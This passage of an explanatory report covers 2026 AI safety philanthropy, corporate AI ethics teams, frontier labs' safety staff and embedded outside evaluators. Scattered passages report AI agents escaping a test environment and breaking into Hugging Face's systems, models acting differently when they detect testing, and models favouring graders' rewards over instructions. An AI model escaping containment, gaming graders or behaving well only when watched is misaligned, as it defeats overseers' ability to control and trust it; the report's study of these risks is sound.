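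Some of the money in the 2026 total may be counted twice. BlueDot, one of the five smaller funders, makes grants partly with money it received from Coefficient. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and another small fund passed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grant money came from Coefficient, these overlaps would add up to about $16 million, or less than 1% of the total. There might be a larger overlap in Longview's figure, since Longview mostly directs other people's donations.

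Much of the 2026 column consists of targets, which is a bigger problem. Longview's $200 million comes from recruitment material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic says it will give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, including animal welfare. For both, the cautious column uses the amount they gave in 2025. In August, Astralis said it had raised $60 million and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year.

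The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the hardest to assess. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Its definition of resilience covers protection against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only some of that is work on existential risk.

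Using the cautious figures and excluding overlaps, the total for 2026 is about $1.45 billion. Most of this is Coefficient's $1 billion. Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. Manifund describes the money as being for catastrophic risks, which would normally include pandemics, but Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far this year.

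These numbers don't quite match other comments by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports his estimate that Coefficient will give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. Subtracting biosecurity funding as well leaves at most $850 million for AI and everything else. Berger may have been rounding, or the two figures may reflect different ways of counting multi-year grants.

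Multi-year grants make the annual totals look larger than annual spending. Coefficient has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. It has also approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Much of this money will pay salaries in 2027 and 2028, even if all of it is counted towards 2026.

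Funding has nonetheless grown. Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, twice that in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Manifund's database lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants since 2007, and the amount expected for 2026 is about half that total. When 80,000 Hours compared spending across causes, it used $1 billion a year as a deliberately high estimate for AI alignment and control, but actual spending may soon exceed that.

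These totals exclude government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. They also exclude computing power that Nvidia has promised to safety and security researchers in Britain and values at $250 million over five years.

### Is money still what the field lacks?

The corrected 2025 total comes to about $460,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the count. The figure is higher for those who depend on donations, because around 250 of the 1,100 work for AI developers or government bodies that pay their own staff. Some of the money buys computing power and some is for later years, but the amount per person is so large that the count probably leaves out many people.

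Judging by this sum, large organisations also no longer seem short of funds. Coefficient says that "staff time" is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has simplified its procedures, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. The mathematicians' institute that Jacob Tsimerman founded got its first $10 million twelve days after the first conversation.

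Manifund's figures imply that about 140 people across all 13 funders will hand out the $1.85 billion, an average of $13 million per person. Only three people are publicly known to work on the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme. With so few staff, funders are likely to prefer a few very large grants to hundreds of small ones, because a small grant takes nearly as long to check as a large one. More than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

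Small projects have had a harder time getting funded. When a new initiative called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but there was only enough money to fund 33. BlueDot fills part of this gap with quick grants of up to $20,000, and had made nearly 1,200 of them by November.

An established AI safety research group with a good plan for spending $20 million now has a decent chance of getting the money. The field as a whole lacked funding in 2014, and newcomers with unproven ideas still do.

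### Who gives it

Coefficient provided about 70% of the corrected total for 2025. Its share for 2026 will be between 54% (if every other funder meets its target) and about 69% (on the cautious figures). Most of the money it gives comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the married couple behind it, but it also advises other donors. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all its causes, including over $200 million from other donors.

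Some of the money that other funders distribute also comes from Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute only Jaan Tallinn's money. In its main round for 2026, Tallinn is paying for $34 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz for $29 million. When Lightcone Commons launched in July, it expected about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn in its first round.

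An organization can therefore list several backers and still get most of its money from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement from a Californian safety institute, names five principal supporters for its 2025 funding. Longterm Wiki (2026), which compiles grant records, lists a $28.7 million, three-year grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI in September 2025. Unless the total was well over $30 million, the other four supporters can't have contributed much.

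As with the early institutes, many organisations could suffer at once if one donor changed their mind, and no one else could quickly replace Moskovitz and Tuna. Organisations might also hesitate to pursue ideas that Coefficient dislikes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the head of an animal welfare charity, who says that groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. AI safety groups have little choice but to do so.

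The smaller funders have different priorities. Tallinn's include legal limits on AI, such as speed limits, off-switches and certification for data centres. Lightcone Commons pays part-time evaluators to recommend grants, among them Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. Macroscopic is interested in how advanced AI systems might cooperate with each other and whether they might suffer. Astralis concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China, and pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates.

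### How the money depends on AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna made their fortune from Facebook, but the next large donors are likely to be people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways in which some of this wealth could reach charities.

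Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Its employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at the price of the public sale. The company's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders are not legally required to fulfill them.

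The value of all this depends on the share price, which has moved a lot. The fund's shares were worth about $94 billion when trading opened on 19 November and about $74 billion at the close four days later. That fall of $20 billion is more than ten times what all the funders in the table expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The founders' pledge had risen in value a few weeks earlier. The estimate in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) was based on the price private investors had last paid. By the time of the public sale, the pledge was worth 40% more, though the founders had promised no additional shares.

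The money also won't arrive soon. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Even then, many employees will probably donate through donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Manifund expects the foundation to spend $250 million on AI resilience in 2026, about 0.2% of the stake's value.

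Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Berger, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together hold $370 billion in charitable assets. Her model assumes that they would give away a tenth of this each year, or $37 billion. A twentieth of that annual sum would double AI safety's 2026 funding.

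Work on reducing the risk might not get even a twentieth of this money. Anthropic says its own safety research will stay inside the company, and the one use it has suggested for the Public Benefit Fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. It has separately promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients include a food bank and a winter shelter. Global health and animal charities hope for a share of the employees' money. Anthropic did give $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that money came from the company, which has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

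### Can AI wealth pay for independent scrutiny?

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI models. Redwood runs largely on philanthropy, including a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025.

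TNW uses this case to argue that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' own share prices. If AI shares fell, it says, the budget for checking AI would shrink just when the case for checking it got stronger. The point about dependence is a fair warning about the next wave of donors, but it isn't yet true of Coefficient, whose money still comes overwhelmingly from Facebook.

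Whether a fall in AI shares would leave the field short of money it needs depends on why they fell. If investors sold because AI had turned out to be less powerful than they hoped, there would be less danger to study, and a smaller budget might be reasonable. If they sold because an AI system had caused a disaster, the field would lose money when it needed it most. Promised funding can disappear suddenly, as it did when Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud was exposed.

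Another worry is conflict of interest, which would be greatest when shares were doing well. A donor with billions of dollars in an AI company would lose money if campaigners won strict regulation or a halt to AI development. Such a donor might prefer to fund research that makes AI safer to sell, without consciously putting profit first. Grantees might also learn to avoid criticising the company.

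Moskovitz and Tuna have faced this directly, because they were early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). On the day the shares started trading, Moskovitz also told the newspaper that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," which a donor protecting an investment would be unlikely to say at that time.

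But the couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell what it will do with the shares or whether it funds AI safety. If it does, some of the field's money would still depend on Anthropic's value, even though the couple no longer gain from the shares.

Coefficient has since adopted a more open policy for its own investments. It sometimes buys shares in young companies working on AI or biosecurity when it thinks an investment will do more good than a grant. On 22 October 2026 it announced that, by default, it will give those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. This is meant to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The charity says Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

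This policy addresses the conflict of interest well, at least for Coefficient, which gives up the profits to a charity that has no role in AI policy. The words "by default" leave room for exceptions, though. The policy also doesn't reduce the field's dependence on one funder, and it doesn't cover future donors who keep their shares. Astralis goes further on donors by refusing money from the major AI companies and their employees, but it expects to provide only about 5% of the 2026 total.

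The OpenAI Foundation can't easily copy either of them. Its wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares, it appoints OpenAI's board, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience team. It could still pay for excellent research, but a group that wanted to campaign against OpenAI, or investigate it without permission, would do better to seek funding elsewhere.

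## What do corporate AI ethics teams work on, and does it include extinction?

Corporate AI ethics teams work mostly on harms that a product could cause soon after launch, such as bad medical advice or violent images. They rarely work on extinction. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of human control to the risks it tracks in its most advanced models, but had not yet worked out how to test for it. Several of the best-known ethics teams no longer exist.

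Some accounts still treat these teams as a response to existential risk. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* described the dangers of AI as "possibly existential" and noted that Microsoft still had three other groups working on them. But one of the closed team's last projects was a memo about how an image generator could hurt artists.

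### A week's work

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features (about 48 a week) before release, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

A review starts when an employee fills out a short factual questionnaire about the planned product. Software uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. The product team then lists what could go wrong, tests for it, adds safeguards and shows the results to reviewers. A product needs a stricter "Sensitive Use" review if it could seriously injure people, restrict their human rights, or affect their legal status or chances in life. Examples would include software that decides which patients get care first and cameras that could interfere with the right to protest. More than 450 cases, or about nine a week, got this stricter review.

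Microsoft's health assistant, Copilot Health, went through one of these reviews. The reviewers and the product team worried that people would leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not think to mention a recent long flight, which could mean the pain is much more serious. The team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it.

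Microsoft's testers first tried the image generator MAI-Image-1 without any safety filters, then switched the filters on and tried to get round them. They noticed that a harmless request, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children even though it didn't mention children. They made the filter for images of children stricter, knowing it would also block some innocent pictures.

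Routine work also includes checks for bias. Microsoft's standard tests include one for fair representation of people. Meta's Responsible AI team looked at whether the company was training its models on sufficiently diverse information, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*.

Other staff attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses, a practice the industry calls red teaming. Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's main content team completed over 350 exercises that year, covering dangers such as harm to children.

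Much of the remaining work is documentation and training. Since January 2026, Microsoft has published 20 "cards", short documents that explain what a product can do, where it fails and how to use it safely. It also ran workshops for more than 3,000 engineers on finding weaknesses in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### How many people do this, and whom do they answer to?

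Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps set the company's rules and runs the Sensitive Use reviews. Employees known as responsible AI champions help product groups follow the rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a council of vice presidents from across the business, which oversees the programme.

In its 2024 report, Microsoft put its "responsible AI community" at over 400 people, up from 350 in the middle of 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), more than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time, and some of the additions were existing employees. Microsoft's responsible AI staff was therefore about as large as the whole AI safety field was thought to be in 2022. Including corporate ethics staff in estimates of the extinction risk workforce would greatly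 increase the number of people counted as working on it.

The group was a small share of Microsoft's workforce, though. Center for AI Policy's *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), an analysis from a campaign group, converts the 400 into about 300 full-time jobs, or about 4% of the 7,133 AI employees Microsoft had in March 2023. The 300 is a guess, and if the part-timers did very little, the share would be closer to 3%.

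The campaign group also objected to what Microsoft counted as safety research. Some of the work in the 2024 report examined whether customers found a product useful, including research on when code suggestions help programmers. The group thought this sounded more like market research, which seems fair.

Google's report doesn't give staff numbers, but it describes who approves what. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of new models. Products built on those models go through separate reviews by central experts. A newer body, the AGI Futures Council, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Its members are senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, so questions about very advanced AI reach the top of the company.

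### Where loss of control comes in

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy searched Microsoft's 40-page report for words such as "disaster", "catastrophe" and "weapon" and found none. A word search can miss a risk described in other terms, but Microsoft has since gone further, acknowledging in later documents that AI agents could increase the risk of losing effective control.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers the company's most advanced models, defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. This is very close to what people who worry about extinction have in mind.

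Microsoft describes low, medium, high and critical levels of risk for three of the five dangers it tracks. A model would pose a critical risk from autonomy, for instance, if it could do all the work of AI research much more cheaply than people. A model with a high or critical score needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft has no such levels for loss of control, and wrote in February that it was still researching how to test for it before release and how much risk to accept.

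Microsoft's list of changes links the update that added loss of control to new rules in the European Union, New York and California. Microsoft later said that the changes did "not reflect shifts in operational policy". It seems that regulation prompted the addition at least as much as alarm inside the company did, and that the addition changed little in practice at first.

Daily work focuses mostly on risks other than loss of control. In August 2026, Microsoft released a public preview of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model. Its developers had concentrated on harmful content, cyber misuse and "agentic risks", and only the last of these might include loss of control. Of the safety and security cases Microsoft opened in 2025, about 21% involved leaks of information and 13% involved harm caused by AI, while loss of control had no category of its own.

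Google's report covers more research on advanced AI. It describes work from April 2025 on how AI systems might become misaligned and deceive their users, and on using other AI systems to help people oversee them. A paper from December 2025 considers whether many limited agents working together could amount to AGI, in which case checking each one separately would not be enough. Google is also working with the UK's AI Security Institute on ways to monitor a model's reasoning for problems.

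This work does address loss of control, but it is research on future systems and mostly separate from the launch reviews. Google could do it without an ethics team. The report never mentions human extinction. It uses "existential" only for challenges that AI might help solve, such as floods and blindness. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the Google blog post introducing the report, calls these "major societal challenges" instead.

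### The teams that closed

In 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, one of its leading AI ethics researchers. Platformer links the dismissal to a paper she wrote criticising large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, instead mentions her criticism of Google's record on diversity, an account the company disputed. Several other leaders of the department left in the uproar that followed.

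Between September 2022 and November 2023, four companies closed or split up five teams.

| Team | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Disbanded in September 2022; most members moved to product teams |
| Twitter, ethical AI | No figure | Closed in November 2022, days after Elon Musk took over |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | Closed in March 2023 |
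| Amazon's Twitch, ethical AI | No figure | Laid off in March 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | No figure | Split up in November 2023; most members moved to the generative AI team |

The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that Google had cut responsible AI jobs too. Google told Bove that the claims were "inaccurate" and that it was still investing in these teams.

Technology companies were cutting many jobs at the time, including 10,000 at Microsoft, so the closures don't prove that anyone was targeting ethics teams. At Twitter, however, staff knew that Musk intended to close the team, and they rushed to publish months of research before he arrived.

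Microsoft's motives are unusually well documented because Platformer obtained a recording of the October 2022 meeting where the company broke up most of its ethics team. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When one employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company could do to society, Montgomery said the pressures remained the same.

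Competition over chatbots can't explain every closure, because Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team and Twitter closed its ethics team before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

### Did the work move into product teams?

The companies usually reply that they moved ethics work closer to the people who build products. Montgomery told the Microsoft team that it was "evolving", not going away, but the company closed it five months later.

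Microsoft's reply was partly true. Most of the ethics and society team's original 30 members had moved to other jobs in the company. Microsoft told Bove that it had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, and its responsible AI community grew in the months after the closure. Even at its largest, the team would have been less than a tenth of that community. The Sensitive Use programme has also grown. It has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, including about 450 in the latest year, roughly twice the earlier annual average.

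Microsoft lost a central group that helped designers turn general principles into decisions. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would look at the official principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team wrote rules where none existed and designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine what could go wrong.

Moving ethics staff into product teams lets them learn about a product early, while it is still easy to change, and understand how it works. But they may then answer to a manager whose main task is to launch the product, which makes it harder for them to say no.

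Meta's version of the reply is weaker. In March 2023 its director of Responsible AI, Esteban Arcaute, told Bove that the work remained a priority, but eight months later Meta split up the team. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) links the split to a plan to put more resources into generative AI. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* quotes a spokesman, Jon Carvill, who said the change would help Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". He also said the former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

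NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), based on internal documents, reports that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, people had done almost all of these assessments, which check whether a new feature could invade users' privacy, harm children or spread false information. Under the new process, product teams fill in a questionnaire and an AI system judges the risk.

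Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle complex cases, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Products in the European Union would keep a separate process. But the documents NPR saw included critical updates to Meta's algorithms among the changes that AI would mostly approve, so either Meta defines low risk very broadly or its assurance was incomplete.

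TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* explains that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, has required Meta's privacy reviews since 2012. Meta says it has spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme. Legal duties seem to have protected the reviews better than Meta's commitment to ethics protected its ethics teams, though the law still allows Meta to replace the reviewers.

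The work has grown across the industry since the closures. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports more safety tests and more organisations with responsible AI policies. It concludes that this growth is uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse technology companies of "ethics washing", which means hiring ethicists and publishing principles to improve their reputation or discourage regulation, while releasing much the same products as they would have anyway. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The accusation is against the company, and its ethicists may be sincere.

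In a 2022 memo, Microsoft's ethics and society team warned that users of the company's image generator, Bing Image Creator, could type an artist's name and get pictures almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users could buy the artists' own work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool in response to the memo.

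Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made smaller changes. The team's memo stressed the danger to Microsoft's brand as well as the harm to artists. The team probably knew that its managers would find the argument about the brand more persuasive.

Outsiders can't easily judge how often such advice works. Companies choose what to put in their reports, while leaks tend to come from staff whose advice failed. When a warning succeeds, the dangerous feature never appears and few people hear about the warning. Managers also have a reason to discourage written warnings, because they could later become evidence against the company in court.

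Reviews do change products, which is the best answer to the charge. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can send emails and manage calendars, asks for approval before it sends or alters anything, unless the user has already given permission. It won't evaluate the performance of individual employees. Microsoft also bans some uses of AI, however good a team's safeguards are.

Still, companies give up fairly little by making changes like these. An approval button doesn't stop Microsoft from selling the agent, and may even reassure business customers. When the ethics and society team got in the way of moving quickly, Microsoft chose speed. Ethics staff seem to have a good deal of influence over how a company launches a product and much less over whether it does. Their influence is more than cosmetic, but it isn't the kind needed to stop a dangerous system.

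Microsoft's current structure could help with this or make it worse. Scott, one of the two executives whose impatience Montgomery described in 2022, now helps lead the council that oversees responsible AI. He has the authority to act on a warning, but also strong reasons to want the product released.

### Can ethics work help to prevent extinction anyway?

Many people who work on AI ethics don't believe AI is likely to cause extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of the disagreement between the AI ethics and AI safety communities to this question. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they can't control. Ethics researchers tend to consider this extremely unlikely, or even impossible, in the foreseeable future. Some also argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

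Bristow and colleagues warn that these are broad generalisations and that many researchers fit neither camp. They also describe a research community, so staff at Microsoft or Google may think differently.

People can also reduce a risk they don't believe in. Bristow and colleagues find that the two communities want many of the same laws and fear that design flaws built in today will be hard to remove later. Both also think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously.

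Some of their methods overlap as well. Researchers at Microsoft found that some models change their behaviour when they detect that someone is testing them. The models were more likely to help with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical. Ethics reviewers need to know this because it makes product tests less reliable, and alignment researchers see it as a small, early version of a much worse problem, in which a system behaves well only while people are checking it.

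In Google's web-browsing agent, a second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that don't match what the user wants. Users must confirm payments and social media posts themselves. Google built these safeguards to protect its customers from scams and mistakes, but researchers who study how to contain a misaligned AI use similar ideas. A company that already reviews every launch can also add a test for loss of control without first having to create a review process.

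Such safeguards have limits. An approval button, for example, offers little protection against a system that is good at deceiving the person who presses it or that can bypass the button altogether.

Most ethics reviews happen shortly before a product reaches customers, but a dangerous system could do harm before the review. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during testing, so a launch review would have come too late. To address this, Microsoft checks its most advanced models for dangerous abilities during training as well as before release.

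Simply having an ethics team is therefore almost no evidence that a company takes extinction seriously. Work such as Google's on deceptive AI is better evidence, whichever department does it. Microsoft has also promised to pause the development of a model if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough. A pause would be costly and a convincing sign of concern, but it is hard to say what would trigger one until the company decides how much risk of losing control is too much.

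## Do the AI companies' own safety teams show that the companies take the risk seriously?

The leading AI developers employ people whose whole job is to keep advanced models under control, so their safety teams are far better evidence than ethics teams that the developers worry about extinction. The companies' record on slowing down is more mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some training for safety reasons in 2026, after they and two other companies had weakened earlier promises to pause.

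### What do the teams do, and how big are they?

Ethics reviewers look mostly at products, whereas safety researchers study the underlying model, often during training. They check whether it has dangerous abilities or has learned to work against its developers. Some look inside the model to see how it reaches its answers. Others design tests that tempt it to cheat, or use a second AI system to monitor it.

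Some of the findings are embarrassing for the company. Apollo Research tests models for deception. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. As training went on, models could increasingly favour whatever the grader seemed likely to reward over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. The agent that circled in a racing game to collect points had a harmless version of the same fault.

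Current staff figures are poor. The September 2025 count of the AI safety field at least covers several companies by the same method.

| Company | Safety staff in the September 2025 count | Computing power for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 technical; policy staff left out | About 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 policy | Promised a fifth of its mid-2023 computing power; no current figure |
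| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 policy | No figure |
| Meta | 5 technical | No figure |
| xAI | None listed | No figure |

These add up to 110 people, almost certainly an undercount. The count lists all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, the study of how models work inside, although the company also has an Alignment Science team. The count is also more than a year old, and these companies have grown quickly. The gap at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may be real. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI developers, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

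The most useful figure for computing power is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of what it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI itself took about 12%. The estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. In its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if AI developers agreed to slow down together.

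Anthropic's budget is so large that even 6% of it could be a substantial sum. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of running its models for customers. If half of that went on research and development (a guess), safety's 6% would be worth about $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. That could be nearly as much as all the philanthropic funders together commit in 2026, which may be about $1.45 billion. On the same guess, Anthropic would be spending almost $19 billion a year on the other 94%.

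### What happened to OpenAI's teams?

OpenAI has made the biggest promise to a safety team, but it has also closed the most safety teams. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July, spread over the four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining work.

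The team's best-known experiment used a weak model, GPT-2, to supervise a much stronger one, GPT-4. The weak model stood in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor but worse than it could have done if trained on correct answers, so the method looked promising but was far from a solution.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received close to the 20% of compute it was promised and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into the rest of its research, but didn't say how many people it moved. Daniel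 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told *Fortune* in August that departures had cut the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to about 16.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. According to You's figures, OpenAI's spending on computing roughly triples each year. By 2026 the team's yearly share would probably have been less than 1% of the total, so OpenAI would have given up very little by keeping the promise.

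The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready for human-level AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, wanting more freedom to publish. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups, without saying how many there were. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

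OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to explain the company's mission to its employees and the public, so despite its name the team did little or no alignment research. When OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, six or seven people moved to other jobs and Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, which is plausible for a team of that size and purpose.

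Only the Superalignment closure is strong evidence against OpenAI. The company continued alignment research afterward, including work with Apollo. In September 2026 it also appointed Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work, to its board and the board's safety committee. But the closure does show that a safety team keeps its resources only as long as managers want it to, even when the company has publicly announced them.

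### Letting outsiders in

Outside testers can make it harder for a company to neglect safety quietly, but until recently they worked largely on the companies' terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up, which METR (2026) disclosed at the top. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw partway through and remove private information. METR admits that some details supporting its main claims were removed this way without a note to readers.

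On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

Anthropic's arrangement began in October. Its terms, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they examine. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can insist on removing certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including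 SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four groups, which it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

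Under Apollo's publishing terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers of the final report should therefore be able to see roughly where information is missing.

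The assessors can see much less than an employee can. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff. If someone who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which would discourage most people with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

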